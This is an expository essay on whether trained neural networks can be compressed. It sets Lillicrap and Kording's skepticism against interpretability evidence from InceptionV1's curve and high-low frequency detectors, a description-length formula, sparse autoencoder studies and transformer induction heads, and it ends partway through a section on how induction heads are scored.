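# Reused features and circuit motifs as evidence that trained networks are compressible

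## What it means to compress a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. Engineers can state exactly how they trained the network and can inspect every weight, but they generally cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Compressing a trained network, in the sense that matters for understanding, means finding a description much shorter than the list of its weights from which someone could still recover what it computes.

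Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that nobody has a short description of a network trained on a hard task, and that perhaps none exists. They held that we understand these networks best through the short program that trains them. Since then, interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have reported that certain parts recur many times. A recurring part needs to be described only once, so this repetition looks like evidence against Lillicrap and Kording. The strength of the evidence depends on where the parts recur and how much of the network they account for.

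### Weights, features and circuits

A network's neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products. In a common design, it outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training, so describing a trained network mainly means describing its weights. Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which apply one small grid of weights at every position in the image. Such a network can detect vertical edges anywhere in the image while storing only one set of weights for the detector.

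A network's recipe consists of its architecture (which neurons connect to which), its objective (the score that training tries to improve) and its learning rule (how each example changes the weights). The recipe does not include the training data, which are counted separately.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out most of the vocabulary for describing what training produces in a network's weights. Its examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The paper defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The useful features respond to a property one can put into words, such as a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper attributes such neurons to superposition, in which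 a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

The window, wheel and car detectors and the weights that connect them form a small circuit, a subgraph of the network that carries out a computation we can describe. Some features within a layer form families that detect variants of the same thing, such as curves at different angles. A family is equivariant when transforming the input permutes its members' responses in a matching way. For example, when we rotate the image, the curve detector for the next angle responds instead.

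A motif is more abstract than a family. It is a pattern of connection that recurs in many circuits, whatever those circuits detect. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then joins them in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this motif "unioning over cases". Members of a family can have almost the same weights after accounting for rotation. Motifs help compression much less, because two instances share only the pattern of connection and nearly every weight still has to be specified separately.

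Most language models use another architecture, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head computes how relevant each earlier position is, then brings over a mix of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. Blocks of ordinary neurons then process each position separately. The heads in a model all have the same form, but each has its own weights.

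### Why Lillicrap and Kording expect no short description

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording observe that practitioners understand the code well enough to teach it, vary it and apply it to new problems. Practitioners also have a complete description of the trained network, since they can compute anything they like about it, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they understand how it works. Because the code is so much shorter than the list of weights, they treat a compact description as necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far, though they allow that some other kind of intelligence might not need one.

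Lillicrap and Kording explain compressibility with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. With 800 moves and 100 options per move, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and a fact that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that unbeatable Go would take so many rules that we cannot know the number, and that the rules have a heavy tail, so if someone kept only the few most important ones, the rest would still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, in their view largely without success.

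The huge number of possible Go games does not by itself show that Go lacks a short policy, because a vast game can have a tiny one. Nim, in which players take objects from heaps, can have any number of heaps, yet one short rule in binary arithmetic picks a winning move whenever there is one. Long effort has produced no short policy for Go, which is decent evidence that none exists, but one could still be found.

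Their deeper reason is that the information in the weights comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and people probably aren't born knowing them. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and hold more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that does what people do needs a comparable amount of information, which it gets from training on data from the world. If the world is full of peculiarities, a description of the weights has to be long too. Lillicrap and Kording do expect us to be good at building models of simple domains, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes while the head turns.

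Lillicrap and Kording therefore argue that one can communicate the recipe but not the trained state. For example, the papers on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and AlphaGo, the Go program, give the architecture, objective and learning rule in a few equations, and only point to the sources of the data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that the data are hard to communicate too, since someone who heard the contents and labels of all the images read out would not meaningfully understand the whole.

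The recipe is short, but it does not determine the network without the data, and a large image collection can easily take more storage than the weights trained on it. Lillicrap and Kording recommend understanding the process that produces the trained network, but they do not offer a shorter complete description of the network itself.

They also consider the hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. They reply that a gas can be summarized this way because its atoms are alike and exchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry a memory that goes back to birth. Researchers can test whether neurons in artificial networks are similarly unique. If many turn out to be near-copies of a few types, they are partly exchangeable.

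Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the brain's circuit motifs, which they think genes likely specify, over its exact connections, which the brain likely learns. On this view, the brain's repeated structure comes from the recipe that builds it. Artificial networks can also learn repeated structure. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) describes networks that learn several transformed copies of one feature, although no designer built in the symmetry.

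Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if an intermediate language let us write high-level code that directly constructs a powerful network for image recognition or Go, with no training. This test is strict because a researcher could name the parts of a network, or predict which pictures excite a neuron, and still be unable to write down weights that work. Olah and colleagues have set the weights of one small piece by hand, a curve-detecting circuit, but that is far from constructing a whole classifier. The test is lenient in one respect, since the constructed network only has to perform well and may differ from the trained one in every weight.

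They leave open whether anyone will pass it. People may come to understand a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Or someone may prove that such understanding is impossible for complex tasks, or only superhuman minds may be capable of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, that is, when they succeed on examples they have not seen. They argue partly that a network can generalise only by learning regularities in its data, and that regularity is compressibility. This seems right, but it shows that the data were compressible, not that the weights are. A network could have learned the regularities in a billion photographs and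 still store many facts in its weights that nobody can compress further.

### Four kinds of reuse

When researchers report that a part recurs, they may mean that one network contains several copies of it, that separately trained networks contain it, that one network uses it for several tasks, or that it does the same job on many inputs. Only copies inside one network directly shorten the description of that network's weights.

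If a layer has ten curve detectors that differ only by a rotation, one can describe them with one set of weights and ten angles instead of ten sets of weights. This description is shorter because the ten sets repeat the same information.

Reuse across networks is called universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form in separately trained networks. If two networks each have exactly one curve detector, a single entry in a shared library can describe both detectors. This shortens the combined description of the two networks, but not the description of either one alone. A reader who already knows the library can also understand a new network faster, though a full description still has to include the library once.

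Lillicrap and Kording could accept a good deal of universality without giving up their view. Two networks trained on the same world might both store the same long list of facts about balloons, and this overlap would not make the list any shorter.

Similarly, if an attention head contributes to ten tasks, the model stores its weights only once, so this reuse leaves no duplicate weights to remove. Researchers explaining all ten tasks need to explain the head only once, which may save a research programme years of work. But reuse across tasks doesn't change the size of the description relative to the weights unless the model also contains copies of the head elsewhere.

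Something counts as a part only if it is reused across inputs. A dog-head detector that fired for only one photograph would be a memory of that photograph. The three rules of tic-tac-toe are reused in all 255,168 games, which makes them far shorter than a table listing the right move in every position. A trained network is likewise far shorter than a table of its answers to every possible input, and its convolutional layers apply one set of weights across the whole picture. The list of weights already reflects these savings, so they are not evidence that the list can be compressed further.

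### Counting the length

In information theory, the description length of something is the number of bits it takes to state it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the standard criterion for compression: a model M compresses data D if L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D), where L is description length and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to state what the model leaves unexplained. For a trained network, D is the weights, M is the list of parts and how they fit together, and L(D|M) is the description length of the residual, which is what remains after the identified parts are removed.

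Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, work this out for networks in much more detail. They add the size of the wiring diagram to the size of each distinct component, counting a component once however often the diagram uses it. A separate term measures how much correction the explanation needs to match the model. They also warn that splitting a component into simpler pieces makes each piece shorter to describe but enlarges the diagram, so splitting helps only while the first effect outweighs the second.

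To judge reuse alone, a cruder sum will do. It is a simplification of this kind of accounting, not a formula from Gauderis and colleagues. Let the weights take N bits. Identified parts cover a share c of them, and each part appears g times. One master copy of every part then costs cN/g bits. The uncovered weights cost their full (1 − c)N. The exceptions cost a further rN: where each copy sits, how someone must rotate it, and every departure from the master copy that matters to the result. Division by N gives the length of the new description relative to the old:

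relative length = (1 − c) + c/g + r

If parts cover 10% of the weights and each appears ten times, the relative length is 0.90 + 0.01, or 91% before exceptions. A hundred copies of each part would bring it to 90.1%. No amount of repetition can bring it below 90%, because the uncovered weights are still there in full. The same calculation for larger shares, again before exceptions, gives these values:

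| Share of weights covered (c) | 2 copies of each part | 10 copies | 100 copies | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |

The saving equals c(1 − 1/g) − r. At a given coverage c, two copies of each part (g = 2) already provide half of the most that repetition can save, and ten copies provide nine tenths, so further copies add little. A researcher who has found a part repeated ten times and wants a shorter description should look for other parts, since an eleventh copy that replaces unexplained weights helps mainly by raising c.

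At 10% coverage and ten copies, the saving is nine percentage points, so exceptions that take up 9% of the network cancel the saving. This happens when the copies resemble one another only loosely and the small differences affect what the network does. Whether small differences matter depends partly on how closely we choose to make the description match the original. A loose tolerance makes r small, but the network described may perform worse.

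The baseline can also shift. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) warns that storing the architecture and weights directly can greatly overestimate the information in a network, especially a large model trained on little data. The paper offers an alternative estimate that adds up how far the model's prediction error was above its final value over the course of training. If the true information content is well below the raw storage, a general-purpose compressor may already achieve part of the saving expected from listing repeated parts. The fair comparison is then with the compressed weights, and the same exceptions make up a larger share of that smaller total.

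A short description also doesn't have to be readable. Lillicrap and Kording report that compression techniques can reduce ImageNet networks to about 100,000 free parameters, though not easily much further, and that no human can understand the result. Their claim is therefore narrower than the word "incompressible" suggests. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the difference between compressing and understanding with Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws, but a stenographer could also have compressed them by copying them in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets. Repeated parts have some advantage over blind compression, because a researcher who identifies a part usually also says what it detects. The formula doesn't count this advantage because it measures only length. It also ignores the chance that a part which occurs only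 once has a short description of its own.

The coverage needed depends on how short the description must be. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, sets a very high standard. It argues that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, that an explanation a person can hold in mind takes less than a kilobyte, and that if so short an explanation sufficed, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold reduction. If repetition alone had to achieve it, the repeated parts would have to cover all but a billionth of the weights. But a description can be much shorter than the weights and still be too long for a person to hold in mind. A tenfold reduction would already be a serious result, and by the formula it needs coverage above 90%. At 95% coverage, each part would have to appear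 nineteen times, even with no exceptions to describe.

The commentary's other objection is harder to dismiss. Compression tends to drop the rare cases for which no simple rule works, and much of a model's size may exist to handle them. In the formula, these cases fall in the uncovered share or in r, and either way the description needs bits to encode them. A researcher who reports high coverage therefore has to say what the coverage is a share of. Ten per cent of the neurons in a layer may hold more or less than ten per cent of its weights, and parts that account for most of a network's behaviour on common inputs may cover few of the weights that handle rare ones. The formula's c is a share of the bits needed to store the weights, so a share of anything else has to be converted first.

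## Curve detectors as repetition inside one network

The most closely studied copies of a part within one network are ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, all neurons in its fifth layer, mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. To count them as copies of one part, a researcher has to show that they respond alike once the input is rotated and that rotated versions of the same weights produce those responses.

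### Seven arguments about what the neurons detect

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. None is specific to curves, so researchers can apply them to other features.

The first piece of evidence that these neurons detect curves is feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. This reliably produces images of curves. Because the program adds only what makes the neuron fire more, the result shows that curves cause the firing and don't merely accompany it. Second, the ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly misaligned curves. Third, researchers drew curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only for curves near the expected angle, and they did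 not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

The fourth argument is the first to concern repetition. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one curve detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the one for the next angle started. But two circuits can give matching outputs with quite different weights, so this result alone doesn't justify storing one set of weights for both detectors.

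The other three arguments use the weights. The weights leading into the neurons show a procedure for detecting curves, and nothing in them suggests that the neurons also fire for something else, although Olah and colleagues cannot explain many of the smaller weights. The later neurons that depend most on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if the detectors respond to curves. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a substitute circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Olah and colleagues accept that some rare stimulus other than a curve might still excite the neurons.

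### Measurements on one neuron

The same group examined one of the ten detectors, neuron 379 of mixed3b, in more detail. It fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. One researcher took more than 800 images from across its whole range of activations and sorted them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred angle. Strong activations almost always came from curves, and the most negative values (before the network sets negative values to zero) came from curves at the wrong angle.

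But strong activations are so rare that they barely show on a plot of how often each activation level occurs. To judge what the neuron mostly contributes to later layers, the researchers multiplied each level by its frequency, which gives that level's contribution to the neuron's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that average.

The other 45% comes from images that the labeller put in other groups. When the researchers traced which features of the previous layer had made the neuron fire, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly curveless images. They attributed the rest to the neuron misfiring on noisy images. That may be right, but the experiment does not show how much of the 45% comes from mislabelling and how much from misfiring.

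This impurity matters less for compression than for understanding. If all ten neurons misfire in the same way, one master copy records the misfiring once and the saving is unchanged. Misfires specific to one neuron would have to go into the list of exceptions. The detectors share at least one quirk, a weak response to short lines perpendicular to the curve, which nobody has fully explained. The hand labelling covered only 3b:379, so it doesn't show whether most misfires are shared or specific to one neuron.

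Some of the drawn curves excited a detector to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on the dataset, yet barely visible changes in angle or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. Rotating a detector slightly has the same effect as rotating its input slightly the other way. So if a description gets a copy's orientation wrong by a few degrees, that copy may give quite different activations on some images. Whether this matters depends on how much later layers rely on the exact values.

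### How the weights rotate

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a stripe at a particular angle. The next layers combine these into line detectors and very small curve detectors, and mixed3a combines those into early curve detectors. These early detectors still respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the curve detectors in mixed3b do not.

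A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along the arc that the later neuron detects. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence that a small piece of curve runs in the right direction at each point of the arc. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, which probably helps remove the second response. For a later detector at another angle, the whole pattern of weights rotates with it.

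Olah et al. express this symmetry as a rule about weights:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here a is an early detector, b is a later one, and T replaces each with its rotated counterpart. The rule means that the weights depend on the angle between two detectors and not on where either one points. (The grid itself has to turn as well.)

The paper's example uses four early and four later curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. The sixteen pairs have 25 weights each, or 400 in total. If only relative orientation matters, there are four cases to describe: the same direction, the opposite direction, and a quarter turn either way. These take 100 weights and a rule for rotating them. With n orientations in each layer, the count falls from 25n² to 25n, so ten orientations would reduce it tenfold.

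Olah et al. say they selected these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. A quarter turn is also an unusually convenient rotation, because it maps a square grid exactly onto itself. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and a 5×5 grid turned by 36 degrees no longer lines up with its original positions. Reproducing the rotated weights would require interpolating between the original ones, then correcting the result wherever the interpolation was too rough. The real ten are also unevenly spaced. Corrections for both the interpolation and the uneven spacing add to r, the term for exceptions in the formula for relative length.

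The starting figure of 400 is also a problem because InceptionV1 does not store these 400 numbers. The curve detectors belong to a branch of the layer in which a 1×1 convolution mixes the incoming features into a small number of intermediate channels, and a 5×5 convolution then takes those channels as input. The 5×5 grids in the published diagrams are the products of these two steps, calculated as if the network did not set negative values to zero in between. All the neurons in the branch share the intermediate channels, so the network already stores fewer numbers than it would if it stored the grids directly. A fourfold saving calculated from the diagrams could therefore be much smaller for the stored weights.

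### A curve circuit written by hand

The hand-written circuit tests whether this account of the weights is good enough to rebuild the detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares its neurons with the ones InceptionV1 learned. One researcher chose the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters without copying weights from InceptionV1. The circuit combines Gabor filters into rough line detectors, those into proper line and early curve detectors, and those into full curve detectors, with rotated copies at each stage. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the method as a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers.

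The artificial neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. They lack the robustness of the natural detectors, which respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour, brightness or texture. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the questions of how well anyone can hand-code these detectors, whether the code can handle colour, and how much of the network's performance the hand-coded detectors would recover.

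The artificial circuit omits the small weights that nobody can explain and still responds to plain drawn curves in roughly the right way, so those weights are probably not essential to that task. They may help the natural detectors work on real photographs, with their colours and textures. If so, a short description that drops them would look accurate on simple test images but fail on the images the network was trained to classify.

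The Python program is the kind of high-level code that Lillicrap and Kording's test requires, since a short text with a few rules about rotation generates about 50,000 working parameters without training. Curve detection is not trivial, and classical computer vision has arguably never solved it for varied natural images. But much of the difficulty comes from that variety, which the hand-written version handles poorly. The program also covers only curves, and someone would have to write the rest of the network to sort photographs into categories. The circuit therefore shows that the approach can work for one family, at reduced quality, but it does not meet the test for a whole classifier.

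### Other families in InceptionV1

High-low frequency detectors are a more surprising find than curve detectors. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of fifteen in mixed3a that together span all orientations. Each one combines a group of inputs for fine detail with a group for smooth texture, and the weight pattern rotates from one detector to the next.

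The network also uses this arrangement in reverse. In one circuit, neurons that detect a green-purple boundary at different angles feed into a neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple, at any rotation. Olah et al. point out that the weights follow the same pattern as in the high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

Many families vary in colour instead of angle. Detectors for one hue surrounded by its opposite recur in different hues up to the seventh or eighth layer. In the circuit that Olah et al. show, each detector excites the detector for the same hue in the next layer, inhibits those for nearby hues and hardly affects those for distant hues, so the weights depend on the distance between hues much as the curve weights depend on the angle between curves. Detectors for boundaries between opposite hues vary in both hue and angle. Turning one of these by 180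 degrees is the same as exchanging its hues, so there are half as many different neurons as the number of hues times the number of angles.

Copies at different scales usually sit in different layers. Detectors for small circles appear early and those for large circles appear late, but the same pattern assembles both from curves of the matching size. A description of the network could therefore reuse one pattern across layers as well as within them.

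In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, or for a person beside an animal. This makes sense for photographs, since a dog may face either way but is seldom upside down. The change begins just after mixed3b, where one apparent detector of upward curves responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

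Olah et al. also count looser resemblances as equivariance, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of a dog-head detector, or human and dog versions of the same feature. These resemblances are doubtful as a way to shorten the description of the network, because turning a dog into a human has no simple rule comparable to rotating a grid of weights. The description therefore has to spell out most of the difference between the two sets of weights.

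The motif of unioning over cases appears as early as the second layer, where some neurons take input from two opposite Gabor filters. Each filter responds to an edge that is dark on one particular side, so these neurons respond to the edge whichever side is dark. Much later in the network, the same motif joins the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. When Olah and his team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. But the edge and dog-head circuits share almost no weights, and the compressible part of the dog-head circuit is its mirror symmetry.

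### How much of the network the families cover

The team that studied curve detectors also sorted all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups by hand, using feature visualizations, example photographs and connections to neighbouring layers. They studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes. They suspect that some groups reflect real divisions in the network, but regard many as just convenient categories.

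The first layer is the easiest to categorise, as it consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Line detectors account for about a quarter of the third layer. The fifth layer, mixed3b, is much more varied. It has boundary detectors, curve detectors and crude head detectors, but also many neurons with no simple description. Some of the latter seem to be early steps toward detecting a particular animal's body parts, though they still respond to many other things.

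In his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the same five layers, that is about 845 neurons. The remaining 2,150 or so would be among the nearly 9,000 neurons in later layers, or about 24% of them.

| Group of neurons | Number | Share of about 10,000 neurons |
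|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors in mixed3b | 10 | 0.1% |
| High-low frequency detectors in mixed3a | 15 | 0.15% |
| First five layers | 1,056 | about 11% |
| Neurons understood "quite well" (Olah) | about 3,000 | about 30% |

The 30% does not measure repetition, because a neuron can be well understood without having any copies. Membership of a named group is also weak evidence of repetition by itself, since two texture detectors may respond to textures that no simple transformation relates. However, Olah et al. believe that the vast majority of early features come in versions that differ by rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these. If they are right, one could work out a large part of most early neurons' weights from related neurons.

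The formula for relative length uses shares of weights, not neurons, though the two are similar here. InceptionV1 has nearly seven million weights, and its published layer sizes put about 0.7 million of them in the first five layers. If 80% of those early weights belong to families, and every family has ten exact copies, then c is 0.08 and the network shrinks to 0.92 + 0.008, or 92.8% of its original length. This estimate is generous because it ignores every exception and treats everything the team understood as repeated. Compressing the curve circuit alone would save far less. If the natural circuit is about as large as the 50,000-parameter imitation, it makes up around 0.7% of the network, so describing it perfectly in a few lines of code would save at most that share.

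Compressing the early layers can therefore save at most about a tenth of the network, however regular they are. The later layers hold the rest of the weights, and the symmetry researchers have found there consists largely of mirrored pairs. Even if every weight in the later layers belonged to an exact mirrored pair, those layers would still need half their present length. Nobody has shown that more than a modest share of these weights belong to such pairs. *Image Model Interpretability* lists the search for equivariance in late layers as an open problem.

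### Missing orientations and mixed neurons

Olah and colleagues describe the curve detectors as covering the full circle. Later measurements on drawn curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill these gaps. These double-curve neurons looked like a case of superposition, with two features sharing one neuron.

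In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) tested this with sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. She trained one on the branch of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron detects.

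Gorton also examined one of the double-curve neurons, 3b:359. Her autoencoder split it mainly into three features: a curve at one angle, a curve at the other angle, and a double curve. She suspected that the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, which supports her suspicion. She calls the work a very early report, and it presents examples without measuring how often neurons split this cleanly.

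If the pattern holds, grouping neurons into families underestimates how much structure repeats. One second-layer neuron that the taxonomy left unclassified broke up into familiar kinds of feature: brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. However, the simple arithmetic of rotated weights no longer applies directly. If a missing curve detector exists only as a combination of neurons, rotating another neuron's grid of weights won't recover its weights. The description has to express the connections in terms of features and also record how to convert features back to neurons, and that record adds to its length.

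Superposition also makes circuits harder to read. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five meanings that connects to another neuron with five meanings. The single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and one cannot adjust any of them alone. This weight is hard to treat as a copy of another, even if some of the 25 connections have exact counterparts elsewhere.

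The features are not confined to single branches of a layer either. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the most specialised features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many features were spread over several branches. She had expected each feature to use only the branch whose filter size suited it best. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so they may be easier to isolate than a typical feature. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found examples of specialised branches in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. These later layers may therefore be more organised than their individual neurons show, though related features in one branch are not necessarily copies of each other.

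### Why training produces copies

Image networks had much more repetition before convolution was standard. A network without convolution learns the same edge filters over and over at different positions in the image. Convolution builds this copying into the architecture, and Olah et al. note that it replaces tens of thousands of translated copies of a feature with one neuron. In this case, repetition in trained weights did point to a shorter description, and designers went on to use it.

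Olah et al. tried something similar for rotation. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half the neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half to be insensitive to rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the network learned curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for parting fur and detectors for small sharp bulges, much like the families in the original. This is decent evidence that the researchers had identified real families, since they could predict what a different design would learn. But it doesn't yet show that the shorter description is good enough, because the network's accuracy was, in their word, "abysmal", though they made no effort to tune it.

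A recent theorem explains why a network might learn symmetric weights even when nobody builds them in. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, consider a network whose overall behaviour respects a symmetry, for example by giving every photograph the same label as its mirror image. They also assume its weights are identifiable, which means roughly that any other weights producing the same behaviour differ only by harmless changes, such as renumbering the neurons in a layer.

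Mirroring the weights of the first layer gives a network that treats each photograph as the original network treated its mirror image. By assumption the answers are the same, so the two sets of weights behave identically. Identifiability then implies that they differ only by a harmless change, such as a renumbering of neurons. Mirroring the photograph therefore only exchanges neurons within each hidden layer, which means that each hidden layer is equivariant. The theorem excludes inactive neurons, which have no effect on the output.

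Shahverdi and colleagues can apply this result directly to several kinds of network that mathematicians have already proved identifiable. InceptionV1 is not among them because its neurons use ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, and identifiability remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks.

The theorem also assumes a symmetry of the whole network, and InceptionV1 probably has no exact one. Mirror symmetry comes closest, because a mirrored photograph of a dog is still an ordinary photograph of a dog, and this fits the mirrored pairs in the middle layers. Rotation fits less well because most photographs are upright, so training does little to make the network treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. The rotated curve detectors more likely arise because small patches of a photograph contain edges at every angle, a symmetry that whole images lack.

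Layer-by-layer symmetry also does not guarantee that a network has copies to remove. A neuron that responds equally to a picture and its mirror image satisfies the theorem on its own. A network could therefore be perfectly symmetric and have few duplicate neurons, although the weights inside each neuron would then be symmetric and somewhat shorter to describe.

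## Induction heads as a repeated mechanism in language models

If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again later, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. Transformers make such guesses with induction heads, which are attention heads that complete the pattern A B … A with B. Researchers have found them in dozens of models, from ones with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. They are probably the best-studied recurring part of language models, as curve detectors are for image networks. Whether they make a model easier to compress depends on how well one short rule describes them and how much of the model they account for.

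### How two heads complete a pattern

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the mechanism in small transformers that had attention heads but no blocks of ordinary neurons. Two matrices describe a head. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends. If c is the current token's list of activations, written as a vector, and t is the vector of some earlier token, the head gives that earlier token the score

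score = cᵀ W_QK t

and turns the scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to 1. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head brings back. The head multiplies each earlier vector by W_OV, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to c.

One head cannot complete A B … A by itself. At the second A, it has to attend to B because of the token that came before B, but the vector at B initially describes only B. An earlier head supplies the missing information. At every position it attends to the previous token, whose vector we can call p, and adds P p to the current vector, where P is this earlier head's output-value matrix. The later head's score then becomes

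score = cᵀ W_QK (t + P p) = cᵀ W_QK t + cᵀ W_QK P p

(This leaves out what the earlier head adds to c.) The last term compares the current token with the token before each candidate. If the product W_QK P gives high scores to identical tokens, the later head attends to B, because the current token and the token before B are both A. The head's W_OV then raises the probability of the token it attends to, so the model predicts B.

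According to this account, both W_QK P and W_OV should roughly map tokens to themselves. Elhage and colleagues tested this with eigenvalues. A matrix has a positive eigenvalue when it maps some vector to a positive multiple of itself, so a copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. In the two-layer model they studied, all the induction heads scored near the maximum on this test for both matrices. They caution that positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix copies on average. They later corrected a software error that had hidden some connections. Two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat more complicated than the minimal one.

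Heads in a one-layer transformer instead act as tables that link an earlier token and the current token to a likely next one. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely, and "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely, because the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, splits into several tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries written out in full, though the head stores it in a much more compact form. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding this model to understanding a large database, because we know how to look things up in it but nobody could hold all of it in mind.

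An induction head needs no such table because its rule is the same whatever A and B are. The rule therefore has a short description, but contains none of the peculiar facts that Lillicrap and Kording expect to fill a network's weights. For example, literal induction can help a model write "Knesset" only if the word has already appeared in the text.

### Scoring heads on random tokens

Most transformers contain MLPs, blocks of ordinary neurons that make the weights much harder to interpret. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. An induction head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

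The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct earlier positions when 25 random tokens are repeated four times. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and compares how much the head boosts the attended token with how much it boosts all the others. Many later studies use only the prefix-matching score. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

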